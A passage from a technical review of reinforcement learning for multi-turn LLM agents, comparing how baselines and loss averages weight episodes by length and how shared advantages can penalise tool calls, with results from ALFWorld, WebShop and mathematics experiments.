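$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell R]}{\mathbb{E}[\ell]}$$

where $\ell$ is the number of tokens. The replacement rests on three assumptions:

- The samples come from the current model.
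- The gradients of different tokens are approximately orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up without reinforcing or cancelling one another.
- The sizes of the token gradients follow the same distribution throughout.

If turns are also similar in length, OPO's baseline is close to the turn-weighted mean. For the ALFWorld pair, weighting by tokens gives 1,663/8,109 = 0.205, and weighting by turns gives 0.219. For a task with a success rate of 3/8, 14-turn successes and 50-turn failures, the assumptions imply that moving the baseline from the success rate of 0.375 to the turn-weighted mean of 0.144 cuts the average squared size of the update by about 30%. *Variance Reduction for Long-Horizon LLM-RL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) links sudden collapses in training to gradient variance that grows with episode length, so this reduction could be valuable for agents.

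The argument fails for the toy agent, because its turn-weighted mean is 1/2 but the baseline that minimises the variance is 1/14. The variance of the update from one episode is 0.065 with the episode-weighted mean of 3/8 as the baseline, 0.105 with the turn-weighted mean, and 0.025 with the best baseline. The agent has only one parameter, so the gradients of repeated searches point the same way and add up. The long failure therefore has nine times the squared gradient of an immediate answer, with only three times as many turns.

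A large model's gradients can point in many more directions, but repetition could cause a similar problem. An ALFWorld agent that tries the same failed command thirty times may produce thirty similar gradients, in which case the failure should get more weight than it would based on length alone. If the agent is nearly certain to repeat the command, each gradient is small and the failure should get less weight.

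The first assumption also often fails in agent training. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) derives the best baseline for samples from an older version of the model. That baseline depends on the gradients and on how much more or less probable each sample has become, so it can't be calculated from length alone.

Hao and colleagues tested OPO only on mathematics problems with a single written answer. They first trained a model on long worked solutions, then compared OPO with GRPO, using eight answers per problem and fresh samples for every update. The table gives the average accuracy of one answer, in percent, over the last five checkpoints.

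| Test set | GRPO | OPO |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.10 | 95.26 |
| AIME 2024 | 67.96 | 68.50 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.21 | 50.00 |

The largest difference was on AIME 2025, where the model trained with OPO solved 85.3% of problems at least once in 16 attempts and the one trained with GRPO solved 81.3%. The gap is about one problem in a set of 30. OPO also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of weighting by length.

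Small groups raise a further difficulty, because the turn-weighted mean includes the episode's own length. With $M$ as the total number of turns in the group and $\mu_{-i}$ as the turn-weighted mean of the other episodes,

$$y_i - \mu_{\text{turn}} = \Big(1 - \frac{n_i}{M}\Big)(y_i - \mu_{-i})$$

The corresponding factor for the episode-weighted mean is $(G-1)/G$, the same for every episode. Here the factor is smaller for longer episodes. A longer failure lowers the group's mean more, which reduces its own penalty, and a longer success raises the mean more, which reduces its own credit. The update therefore slightly favors short successes and long failures, as it does under turn-count division.

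In a group of eight, the effect is much weaker than that of turn-count division. If one of the five failures had ended after 14 turns instead of 50, its penalty per turn would have been 0.164 instead of 0.144, before division by the standard deviation. Running to the limit therefore reduces the penalty per turn by about 12%, compared with 72% under turn-count division.

### Which count the code uses

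Published formulas do not always show how the code counts outcomes. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which adds to the usual comparison between episodes a comparison between actions taken in the same situation. Its formula for the episode-level advantage averages over complete episodes, so each outcome counts once. Yet *When Credit Turns Against Tools* cites the GiGPO paper as a source for turn-level normalisation. The formula alone does not show which average Feng and colleagues' library, verl-agent, uses by default. If a developer passes one row per turn to a function written for single answers, the code computes the turn-weighted mean even though the published formula is unchanged.

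| Code or method | How often each outcome counts |
|---|---|
| rLLM's broadcasting procedure | Once per episode |
| AsyncWebRL | Once per episode |
| Feng and colleagues, published formula | Once per episode |
| Agent Lightning, as zzjweb describes it | Once per turn |
| Zhang and colleagues, uncorrected GRPO | Once per turn |
| *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, multi-turn GRPO | Once per turn |

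zzjweb's proposal would let Agent Lightning count each episode once. The code remembers which episodes it has already seen and skips their remaining rows, but only if the user sets `compute_mean_std_cross_all_data` to False. The default would still count every turn, which zzjweb describes as more stable, without giving measurements. The option covers only GRPO, so it would not correct the other algorithms in the library.

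Verl also lists OPO as a separate way to compute advantages, so a developer can deliberately choose a length-weighted baseline. OPO's mean is the same whether an episode occupies one row or fifty, because it weights each row by its token count and the episode's total stays the same. GRPO's mean over rows changes with the number of rows each episode occupies.

An episode can also occupy several rows because the agent ran out of room for its history. Some web-search agents replace the history with a summary and continue, and training then treats each stretch between summaries as a separate piece. ReSum-GRPO, the method in *ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), counts each episode's outcome once in the group's mean and copies the advantage to every piece. It then divides the loss by the total number of pieces, so an episode in five pieces has five times the weight of an unsplit one. Ma, Aster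 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Traverse* that this also lowers the weight of the other episodes. In a batch of eight, splitting one episode into five pieces reduces the weight of each of the other seven from 1/8 to 1/12. They avoid this by training only on the last piece of each episode. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the pieces but multiplies each one's advantage by its share of the episode's tokens, so splitting adds no weight. *ContextPilot* (2026) instead gives each intermediate piece a reward based on the finished episodes that continue from it, and computes the group's mean over pieces, so the number of pieces can affect the mean as well as the loss.

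## Giving long episodes more weight, or equal weight

An episode can take a larger share of an update by running longer, even if it isn't split into pieces. This share is the episode weight, the total coefficient on the episode's tokens in the loss before the advantage is applied. Some researchers want this weight to grow with length, and others want it to be equal for all episodes.

### Episode weight under three averages

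The token mean weights each episode by its share of the tokens, and the row mean weights it by its share of the turns. The equal-episode mean averages over the tokens within each episode and then over episodes, so each of $G$ episodes has a weight of $1/G$. The weights for the ALFWorld pair, a 14-turn success and a 50-turn failure, are as follows.

| Average | Weight of the success | Weight of the failure |
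|---|---|---|
| Token mean | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Row mean | 21.9% | 78.1% |
| Equal-episode mean | 50% | 50% |

The equal-episode mean applies *DeepSeekMath*'s original rule to a whole episode instead of a single answer. Dividing by the number of turns gives the same weights if the code first averages over the tokens within each turn.

To compare the token mean with the equal-episode mean, let $N_i$ be the number of tokens in episode $i$ and $\bar\ell_i$ the average contribution of those tokens, with the advantage included. Then

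$$J_{\text{token}} - J_{\text{equal}} = \frac{\sum_i N_i \bar\ell_i}{\sum_i N_i} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \bar\ell_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(N, \bar\ell)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}$$

Zhang and colleagues derive this identity in *Outcome-Mass Alignment*, with the opposite sign convention. The algebra is the same as for the turn-weighted mean. An appendix of *When Credit Turns Against Tools* applies the same algebra to the credit for tool calls.

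At the first update after sampling, the average contribution of an episode's tokens equals the episode's advantage. With advantages of +1 and −1, the covariance for the pair is −2,391.5 and the average length is 4,054.5 tokens, so the token mean is 0.59 lower than the mean that weights episodes equally. The identity also holds if $\bar\ell_i$ is an episode's average gradient, so the two rules give different updates only if that gradient is correlated with length. The two are usually correlated in ALFWorld, because most long episodes are failures and their tokens have negative advantages.

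### Matching the group mean to the loss

The net push of an update is the sum of the episodes' advantages, each multiplied by its episode's weight. If the sum is negative, the penalties on what the model wrote outweigh the credit.

The table shows the four combinations of group statistics and averaging rule for the ALFWorld pair, using turns as weights for both. Each cell gives the success's term, the failure's term and their sum.

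| | Turn mean (weights 14/64 and 50/64) | Equal episodes (weights 1/2 and 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-weighted statistics (+1.89 and −0.53) | 0.41 − 0.41 = 0 | 0.94 − 0.26 = +0.68 |
| Episode-weighted statistics (+1 and −1) | 0.22 − 0.78 = −0.56 | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 |

For the larger group, with three 14-turn successes and five 50-turn failures, the two nonzero sums are −0.48 and +0.66.

In the uncorrected combination, at the top left, turn-weighted statistics strengthen the success relative to the failure by a factor of 3.57, and the turn mean weakens it by the same factor. These effects cancel, so for this pair the update points in exactly the same direction as the one at the bottom right and is somewhat smaller. Correcting only one of the two choices removes the cancellation.

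In a larger group, the cancellation applies to the successes as a whole and the failures as a whole. If the successes have $S$ turns in total and the failures have $F$, the successes' terms add up to $\sqrt{SF}/(S+F)$ and the failures' terms to $-\sqrt{SF}/(S+F)$. Within each set, a long episode still counts for more than a short one. If the code averages over a whole batch, tasks with long episodes also count for more than tasks with short ones.

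### The two corrections

Outcome-Mass Alignment makes both corrections. Outcome Alignment counts each episode once in the group statistics, and Mass Alignment gives each episode equal weight in the loss.

1. Label every row with the episode it came from, and count the tokens the model wrote in each episode.
2. Take one outcome per episode, compute the group's mean and standard deviation, and write the resulting advantage on all of the episode's rows.
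3. Compute each token's contribution as usual, including the probability ratio and clipping.
4. Add up the contributions within each episode and divide by its number of tokens.
5. Average the results over the episodes.

Outcome Alignment is step 2. It changes nothing in libraries that already count each episode once, such as rLLM. Mass Alignment is steps 4 and 5.

Step 5 is hard to implement because an update rarely processes a whole group at once. The code weights each row by its share of its episode's tokens, then divides by the sum of those shares over the rows it processes together. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are exactly equal only when a complete group is present.

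Their ALFWorld runs processed 32 rows at a time on each GPU, so the pair's 64 rows, 14 from the success and 50 from the failure, would fill two such sets. The weight of each episode would depend on how the rows were mixed. If each set held 7 rows from the success and 25 from the failure, the two episodes would have equal weight. If the first set held all 14 rows from the success, the failure would get about 63% of the weight, assuming turns of equal length and equal weight for the two sets.

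### Household tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on ALFWorld for 150 updates. Their base method uses turn-weighted statistics and the token mean. They tested the agent every five updates. The table shows its final success rate and its average success rate over the run, in percent.

| Corrections | 3B, final | 3B, average | 1.5B, final | 1.5B, average |
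|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 74.2 | 55.5 | 73.4 | 43.5 |
| Outcome only | 61.7 | 44.8 | 38.3 | 22.3 |
| Mass only | 77.3 | 60.1 | 76.6 | 51.0 |
| Both | 81.2 | 58.2 | 82.8 | 46.5 |

Each final score comes from 128 test tasks, so the gains of 7.0 and 9.4 points from applying both corrections together amount to 9 and 12 tasks. Two equally good agents could easily differ by five points. The gains are also smaller when averaged over the last 40 updates. Over that period, the 3B agent succeeded 75.4% of the time with both corrections and 74.1% with neither, and the 1.5B agent succeeded 77.6% and 73.4% of the time.

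Two further runs of each variant at 3B make a benefit more likely.

| Corrections | Final, first run | Final, second run | Average over both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 71.1 | 69.5 | 50.6 |
| Outcome only | 64.1 | 69.5 | 44.8 |
| Mass only | 78.9 | 84.4 | 58.3 |
| Both | 87.5 | 85.2 | 59.6 |

In all four comparisons, both variants with equal episode weights beat the base in final score and average score. Adding Outcome Alignment to Mass Alignment raised the final score every time but lowered the average in three of the four. Learning was usually fastest with Mass Alignment alone.

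Outcome Alignment alone had the lowest average in every comparison. Its most dramatic result, 38.3% with the 1.5B model, comes from a single run because Zhang and colleagues did not report their additional 1.5B runs on ALFWorld. They also did not report any of their 7B runs.

### Why correcting only the outcomes might hurt

Zhang and colleagues show that correcting only the outcomes does badly, but they do not establish why. One possible reason, inferred from the two-by-two table, is that this variant has a strongly negative net push when failures are long.

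This common push cancels only over many fresh samples, and a batch contains only a few responses to any given situation. The code also makes several updates from each batch, such as 25 for a full ALFWorld batch of 6,400 rows processed 256 at a time. After the first update, the samples no longer come from the current model, so the common push no longer averages to exactly zero.

The training records fit the table. At the start of an update, the recorded policy loss is approximately the negative of the net push. Zhang and colleagues report a positive loss for Outcome Alignment alone, a negative loss for Mass Alignment alone and a loss near zero with both. The base's slightly positive loss also fits, because the pair's failed episode has slightly longer responses, so weighting the loss by tokens instead of turns changes the base's net push from 0 to −0.03.

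But a large net push can't be harmful in itself, because Mass Alignment used alone has the largest one in the table (+0.68) and beat the base in every ALFWorld run. If the explanation is right, a surplus of penalties must do more damage than a surplus of credit. This is plausible because lowering the probability of a sampled response raises the probability of untested responses, but the experiments don't isolate this effect.

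Zhang and colleagues also compared the variants' gradients directly. For each group of eight recorded episodes, they computed the model's gradient for each episode, then combined these gradients into an update using each variant's coefficients, without applying it to the model. They compared the updates by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if two updates point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

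| Environment | Failure tokens per success token | Cosine, outcome only and mass only | Cosine, base and both | Size of outcome only / mass only / both, relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.94 / 1.02 / 0.96 |
| ALFWorld | 1.14 | 0.261 | 0.998 | 1.19 / 1.26 / 0.94 |
| ALFWorld | 2.17 | −0.421 | 0.947 | 1.93 / 2.72 / 1.30 |
| ALFWorld | 3.59 | −0.506 | 0.985 | 2.41 / 3.46 / 1.31 |
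| ALFWorld | 8.78 | −0.368 | 0.982 | 2.44 / 5.05 / 1.60 |

When failures are at least twice as long as successes, the corrections have partly opposite effects when each is applied alone, which is consistent with the signs in the two-by-two table. The base and the full method almost coincide, as expected from the cancellation.

This agreement makes the gain from the full method harder to explain. In these five groups and two others that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the full method changed the update's direction by at most about 22 degrees and its size by at most 70%. Small changes in direction could add up over 150 updates. The full method also stops giving extra weight to tasks with long episodes, an effect that comparisons within single groups cannot measure.

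### Shopping tasks and other algorithms

If episode length were the only cause, the corrections should barely matter in WebShop, where successes and failures last about equally long. For example, with equal numbers of each and failures 10% longer, the nonzero entries in the two-by-two table would be only about ±0.05. But the measured differences were large and inconsistent. The table below also includes WebShop-SOL, Zhang and colleagues' modified version of the task.

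| Corrections | WebShop 1.5B, final | WebShop 1.5B, average | WebShop-SOL 3B, final | WebShop-SOL 3B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 65.6 | 39.1 | 64.8 | 39.9 |
| Outcome only | 58.6 | 33.5 | 62.5 | 44.0 |
| Mass only | 52.3 | 39.2 | 66.4 | 42.5 |
| Both | 70.3 | 39.0 | 73.4 | 51.1 |

For the 3B model on ordinary WebShop, applying both corrections together lowered the final success rate from 64.8% to 57.0%. In two more runs at 1.5B, they raised the mean final success rate from 47.3% to 58.2% but lowered the average success rate over training from 30.3% to 29.2%.

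The base method scored 65.6% in the first 1.5B run and about 47% in each of the later two. Part of that drop may come from a change in testing, since the later runs always chose the most probable token and the first run sampled with some randomness. Even so, runs of the same method differed by 18 points, so a difference of 5 or 10 points between single runs on this task is uninformative.

WebShop-SOL changes the reward and when an episode ends. A correct purchase earns 10 points, each failed purchase subtracts 0.1, and an episode without a purchase earns −0.05. If the agent buys only wrong products, it gets its best partial score minus the penalties. An episode ends early only after a correct purchase, so failed episodes last the full 15 turns, just as failed episodes in ALFWorld usually last all 50.

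In this setting, both corrections together raised the final success rate by 8.6 points and the average by 11.2. This supports the idea that the corrections help when failures are longer, but the new reward could also have changed their effect. Outcome Alignment alone raised the average by 4.1 points, which counts against the net-push explanation. The shorter turn limit would make the imbalance weaker than in ALFWorld, but still negative.

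Zhang and colleagues also added both corrections to GiGPO and GSPO on ALFWorld. GSPO clips one probability ratio for a whole response instead of one per token. GiGPO's final success rate rose from 88.3% to 89.8%, a difference of two tasks, and its average rose from 63.1% to 67.3%. GSPO's final rate rose from 65.6% to 70.3%, and its average from 42.8% to 49.2%. These results show that the corrections can work with other algorithms, but they give only a rough idea of the gain because they come from single runs with the 3B model.

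### Should a long failure count for more?

AsyncWebRL removes the division by episode length that Outcome-Mass Alignment adds. Bai and colleagues want long failures to count for more, so that the agent learns to avoid them. They use a divisor of 10 for every episode, so a 5-turn success has a weight of 0.5 and a 20-turn failure has a weight of 2. Zhang and colleagues cite AsyncWebRL as the closest work to their own but choose the opposite rule, which would give both episodes a weight of 1.

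The two papers compared nearly the same two losses, although their descriptions suggest less overlap. AsyncWebRL always counts each outcome once per episode. Its constant-divisor loss is a token mean multiplied by a fixed factor, so it is equivalent to Outcome Alignment alone. Its loss with turn-count division gives episodes nearly equal weight, so it is close to the full method of Zhang and colleagues.

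On ALFWorld, the equal-weight version scored higher than the constant-divisor version, by 19.5 points at 3B in the original runs and by 44.5 points at 1.5B. On web tasks, the two had nearly the same success rates, and episodes were shorter with the constant divisor.

The tie on web tasks occurred despite an imbalance, so a negative net push does not always ruin training. With a success rate of 35% and early average lengths of 5.1 turns for successes and 12.5 for failures, the constant divisor has a net push of about −0.36. This figure is rough because it pools easy and hard tasks, but it is not far from the −0.48 in the ALFWorld example.

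#### The argument from the policy gradient

The token mean is closer to the plain policy gradient because it divides every token's loss in a batch by the same number, so tokens in long episodes count as much as tokens in short ones.

The equal-episode mean gives each episode its own divisor, which can change the direction of the average update. Like turn-count division, it favours short successes and long failures.

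In *EviRover*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) reject the token mean for an agent that inspects images and searches the web. They see no reason for an episode to have more influence merely because the agent repeated a search or wrote more. But longer episodes do have more influence in the exact gradient, because they contain more choices and changing the model's parameters changes the probability of each one. Giving longer episodes less weight can reduce noise in the update, but it also makes the update inexact.

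#### The argument from noise

Fan and colleagues measure how strongly the token mean concentrates an update on a few episodes. If $\text{CV}$ is the standard deviation of episode length divided by its mean, then $N$ episodes count as only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + \text{CV}^2}$$

equally weighted ones. The two episodes of the ALFWorld pair count as 1.48. The group with three 14-turn successes and five 50-turn failures counts as 6.5 episodes instead of eight, so a mix of two lengths costs little. A few exceptionally long episodes among many short ones would cost much more. Fan and colleagues used the equal-episode mean to train their agent but did not report a comparison run with the token mean.

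*VL Norm* (2025) gives a more formal argument for reducing the weight of long episodes, although it was developed for single written answers. It multiplies each answer's summed gradient by a factor proportional to $N_i^{-\alpha}$, where $N_i$ is the answer's length. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives Dr. GRPO's constant divisor, and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives every answer in a group the same total weight.

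If the noise in a summed gradient grows in proportion to length, $\alpha = 1$ gives the least noisy combination. On that assumption, with length measured in turns, switching the ALFWorld pair from a common divisor to equal weights would improve the squared signal-to-noise ratio by 46%, about as much as sampling 46% more episodes. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise describes Dr. GRPO as a tradeoff, with less bias but higher gradient variance.

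The same calculation assumes the weights are unbiased, which is true only if short and long episodes have the same expected gradient. This often isn't the case for agents, because their long episodes are mostly failures.

The violation may do little harm in ALFWorld. Nearly all failures there reach the turn limit, so equal weighting rarely favours a longer failure over a shorter one. It still favours quick successes over slow ones, which is reasonable in a household task. Failures on web tasks may differ more in length, and equal weighting can then encourage needless browsing, as turn-count division can.

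#### Other tests of the averaging rule

In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared the two averages on single answers. They trained two models on mathematics and found that the token mean generally worked better for one model and equal weighting for the other. They argue that the token mean works better when answers vary greatly in length but right and wrong answers have similar average lengths, and that equal weighting works better when lengths vary less overall but wrong answers are much longer.

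The paper's own method averages over the tokens of successes and failures separately, then weights each average by the number of answers in its set. This balances successes against failures, but a long success still counts for more than a short one. Within a group, the update is nearly the same as the one uncorrected agent training already produces when it combines turn-weighted statistics with a token mean.

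On one of the two training sets, the smaller model's average accuracy peaked at 48.8% with the token mean, 49.5% with equal weights and 49.3% with the balanced method. By the end of training, it had fallen to 43.6%, 44.8% and 47.0%, respectively. In this setting, balancing successes and failures helped keep the gains, and giving every answer equal weight did not add to that.

In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the token mean with a mean over sequences for a 4-billion-parameter agent. Success on ALFWorld rose from 62.4% to 72.6%, but it fell on WebShop from 57.7% to 51.3% and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 83.9% to 68.7%. The share of AIME competition problems that the agent solved at least once in four attempts also fell, from 50.0% to 27.6%.

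Each sequence in that code is a single turn, so this test compares the token mean with the row mean. It doesn't test equal episode weights, because a 50-turn failure still has 50 rows under the row mean. The results show that the weight of long responses matters and that its effect depends on the task, but they provide little evidence about the weight of long episodes.

In the most direct outside test, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (*Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, 2026) trained agents to repair software and compared the token mean with equal episode weights. Without a penalty for long responses, the better choice varied with the random seed. In both versions, they sampled one episode per task and standardised the advantages over all tokens. Their equal-weight version therefore resembles Mass Alignment alone, and they did not test the full correction.

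#### Why the two experiments don't settle it

The comparisons on web tasks and in ALFWorld differ in many ways besides the averaging rule.

| | AsyncWebRL | Outcome-Mass Alignment on ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Real websites, seen through screenshots | Simulated household, described in text |
| Model size (parameters) | 8 billion | 1.5 and 3 billion |
| Turn limit in training | 10, 20 or 30 | 50 |
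| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000001 |
| Passes over each batch | 3 | 1 |
| Penalty for moving away from a reference model | None | Coefficient of 0.01 |
| Runs per variant | 1 | 3 at 3B, 1 at 1.5B |

AsyncWebRL also trains asynchronously, on samples up to two policy versions old, and uses only groups that contain both successes and failures. It limits how strongly a single token with a negative advantage can affect the update, which may protect training from a surplus of penalties. Any of these differences could make the constant divisor safer in AsyncWebRL than in ALFWorld.

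Episode length is not comparable between the two either. On ALFWorld, Mass Alignment alone shortened episodes earliest, whereas the near-equal weights in AsyncWebRL were accompanied by longer episodes. But average length on ALFWorld falls whenever the agent succeeds more often, because failures last about 50 turns and successes end sooner. An ALFWorld variant that let the agent give up early would be a better test of whether equal weighting prolongs failures.

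## Tool calls and retries in failed episodes

A shared advantage penalises every tool call in a failed episode, even one that ran a correct program whose output the agent then misread. If failed episodes contain more tool calls, these penalties can outweigh the credit given to calls in successful episodes, and training may make the agent worse at using tools.

### When penalties outweigh credit

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* analyses this balance for multi-turn GRPO, its name for turn-weighted statistics combined with the token mean. A tool token is any token the model writes as part of a call, including the call's opening and closing markers. Total tool credit is the sum of the loss coefficients on these tokens, where each coefficient includes the advantage.

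Suppose a group's successes have $S$ turns in total and its failures have $F$. With rewards of 0 or 1, turn-weighted statistics give each success an advantage of $\sqrt{F/S}$ and each failure one of $-\sqrt{S/F}$. Let $z_S$ and $z_F$ be the average number of tool tokens per turn in successes and failures, and $N$ the number of tokens the model wrote in the whole group. The successes then contain $S z_S$ tool tokens and the failures $F z_F$, so the total tool credit is

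$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(S z_S \sqrt{\frac{F}{S}} - F z_F \sqrt{\frac{S}{F}}\right) = \frac{\sqrt{SF}}{N}\,(z_S - z_F)$$

This is the paper's Proposition 3.1. The factor in front is positive, so the total is negative exactly when failures contain more tool tokens per turn than successes. The success rate affects the size of the total but not its sign. The proposition holds for the first update after sampling, before clipping has any effect.

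For example, an agent might attempt a mathematics problem eight times and succeed in five. Each success has two turns, one with a Python call and one with the answer. In each failure, the agent's code crashes and the agent tries again, so it makes three calls before it answers. Every call is 60 tokens long.

| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 5 | 3 |
| Turns in total | 10 | 12 |
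| Tool tokens in total | 300 | 540 |
| Tool tokens per turn | 30 | 45 |
| Advantage | +1.095 | −0.913 |
| Tool tokens × advantage | +329 | −493 |

The sum before division by $N$ is −164, although most attempts succeeded. The retries alone cause the imbalance. Every episode ends with one turn without a call, so an episode with $k$ calls has a call in $k/(k+1)$ of its turns, which is half in a success and three quarters in a failure.

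The paper reports the same pattern in training. On two sets of mathematics problems, the model answered 66% and 78% of attempts correctly at step 300, but failed attempts had 152 and 138 more tool tokens per turn than successful ones.

### How length weighting changes the sign

The token mean gives more weight to long episodes, which are often failures with many tool calls. To compare the token mean with weighting episodes equally, suppose every turn in the example is 100 tokens long. The table gives the total tool credit for each combination of group statistics and averaging rule.

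| | Token mean | Equal episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-weighted statistics | −0.075 | +0.051 |
| Episode-weighted statistics | −0.211 | −0.073 |

The paper compared the two combinations in the top row on 500 training batches. In 368 of them, or 73.6%, tool credit was positive with equal episode weights and negative with the token mean. The opposite happened in five batches. Across all batches, tool credit was negative in 80.8% with the token mean and in 8.2% with equal weights.

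When failed episodes are longer, as in the ALFWorld pair, combining equal episode weights with turn-weighted statistics gives surplus credit to everything the model writes. In the example, the credit over all tokens is +0.34, which is enough to make tool credit positive too, so the positive sign doesn't show that equal weights treat tools more fairly. If each episode also counts once in the statistics, the surplus disappears and tool credit is −0.073, almost the same as in the uncorrected combination. The 73.6% figure therefore partly reflects a mismatch between the statistics and the weights. An appendix also derives the sign rule for episode-weighted statistics, but the paper reports measured signs only for the top row.

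### Retries after errors

An agent whose code crashes usually tries again. In evaluation episodes at step 500, the model called a tool in the next turn after 89.4% of failed first calls, compared with 11.9% of successful ones. It then wrote a median of 2,048 tokens after a failed call and 107 after a successful one. In the paper's main mathematics experiments, 2,048 tokens is the limit for one response at this model size, so many of the long continuations may contain a response that reached it.

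Retries were more common in episodes that ended in failure:

| Model and task | Retry rate in failures | Retry rate in successes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 31.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 60.6% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 36.8% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 88.7% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, coding | 77.0% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop | 85.3% | 78.1% |

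The table doesn't show that retrying causes failure, because it doesn't compare attempts at the same problem, and hard problems lead to both more crashes and more wrong answers. Some retries are still unproductive. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which tests agents with unreliable tools, classified 48.6% of failed episodes as ineffective continuation, in which the agent kept calling tools intensively after an error but never recovered. It classified another 26.7% as early abandonment.

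The agent can learn to retry rather than give up even when retries have a negative average advantage. Suppose that after a crash the agent succeeds 20% of the time if it retries and 10% of the time if it answers at once, in a group with a mean reward of 0.5. Before division by the standard deviation, the average advantage is −0.3 for retrying and −0.4 for answering. Both are negative, but the expected update shifts probability towards retrying because its advantage is higher.

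### Falling accuracy with steady tool use

In the paper, Qwen2.5-3B was trained on mathematics problems with multi-turn GRPO for 500 steps. Validation accuracy peaked at 38.95% at step 200 and fell to 26.64% by step 500, below the 35% scored by a reference model without tools.

| | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–500 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with at least one call | 67.8% | 72.1% |
| Calls that ran successfully | 69.4% | 48.4% |
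| Calls per successful episode | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Calls per failed episode | 1.13 | 2.03 |
| Extra tool tokens per turn in failures | 24 | 122 |

The model kept using tools, but it wrote worse calls and made almost twice as many in failed episodes. If negative credit simply discouraged calling, the values in the first row should have fallen.

Negative credit might instead make the calls themselves worse. Once a call has begun, penalizing one piece of code raises the probability of other text, some of which will not run. In small batches, these penalties may not cancel out. This could explain why fewer calls ran even though the rate of tool use stayed about the same, but the paper does not test this directly.

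Causation could also run the other way. If something else made the model write broken code, more crashes would lead to more retries, and the retries would produce the negative credit. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right. Tool credit was negative in 404 of the 500 batches, so it must have been negative in at least 104 of the first 200, when accuracy was rising towards its peak.

### Shared searches and broken markers

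Research on search agents offers more direct evidence that penalties can damage useful calls. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In one pair of episodes, the agent is asked who won Australia's 2015 National Rugby League final. It runs nearly the same search in both and retrieves largely the same documents. It then answers "North Queensland Cowboys" in one episode and "North Queensland" in the other, and the shorter answer is marked wrong. The update penalises the search in the failed episode almost as if the search had been bad.

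By step 140, about 60% of wrong episodes began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct episode. Deng and colleagues argue that penalizing these searches makes similar searches in successful episodes less probable, an effect they call lazy likelihood displacement. To measure it, they took several training checkpoints, applied a single GRPO update for one question at a time, and checked whether the correct responses had become more probable. Between steps 120 and 140, the correct responses became less probable for more than half of the questions.

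They then added a penalty that applies when an update lowers the probability of a turn in an episode with a zero or positive advantage. The reward collapsed within 300 steps for all four Qwen models tested without the penalty, but training remained stable with it. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Base rose from 0.350 to 0.480. With a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.2, the penalty only delayed one model's collapse from about step 200 to step 220.

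This intervention is better causal evidence than the timing of negative tool credit, although a penalty that slows changes to the model might also stabilise training for other reasons. Training can collapse without episodes getting longer. In the two 3B models that Deng and colleagues examined, response length and the rate of valid searches stayed nearly constant as training became unstable. Collapse doesn't require turn-weighted statistics either, since their formula counts each outcome once per episode.

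Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, found a different kind of breakdown when they trained small models on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which an agent has to combine several tools over a conversation. GRPO reduced the score of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 3.5% to 0. After training, the model would open a tool call and immediately end its turn. The markers that structure a call had become far too probable.

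The model still had its other abilities. On a second benchmark, ACEBench, it also scored 0 when calls used the training format, while the untrained model scored 31.6%. When calls used a different format, it scored 24.75%, close to the untrained model's 26.0%. A falling execution rate can therefore reflect damaged formatting more than a loss of skill. Hao and colleagues did not measure tool credit, so negative credit could still have contributed to the damage.

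Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training on correct calls raised the score to 20.0% in one version and 25.75% in another. Supervised training before reinforcement learning was less reliable. It brought Qwen2.5-1.5B to 17.25%, but Qwen3-1.7B still collapsed to 0.

### The three parts of TACA

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* proposes Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), which keeps multi-turn GRPO and makes three additions.

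**Advantage Projection** computes the mean advantage over all tool tokens in a group. If the mean is negative, the code raises every tool token's advantage by the same amount to bring the mean to zero. In the example with five successes, the mean is −164/840 = −0.196. Adding 0.196 raises the advantage of tool tokens from +1.095 to +1.291 in successes and from −0.913 to −0.717 in failures. Calls in failed episodes still receive a penalty, and the difference in advantage between successes and failures stays the same.

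**Decision Contrast** compares the mean reward of episodes that used a tool, $\bar R_T$, with that of episodes that answered directly, $\bar R_D$:

$$U = \frac{n}{n+\eta}\,(\bar R_T - \bar R_D)$$

Here $n$ is the size of the smaller set, and the constant $\eta$ shrinks $U$ when that set has few episodes. The code adds a multiple of $U$ to the advantage of the marker that opens a tool call and subtracts it from the advantage of the marker that opens a direct answer. Suppose four of six tool-using episodes succeed and one of two direct-answer episodes succeeds. With $\eta = 2$, $U$ is half of 0.667 − 0.5, or +0.083, so the update slightly favours using the tool. If every episode in the group used a tool, $U$ is zero.

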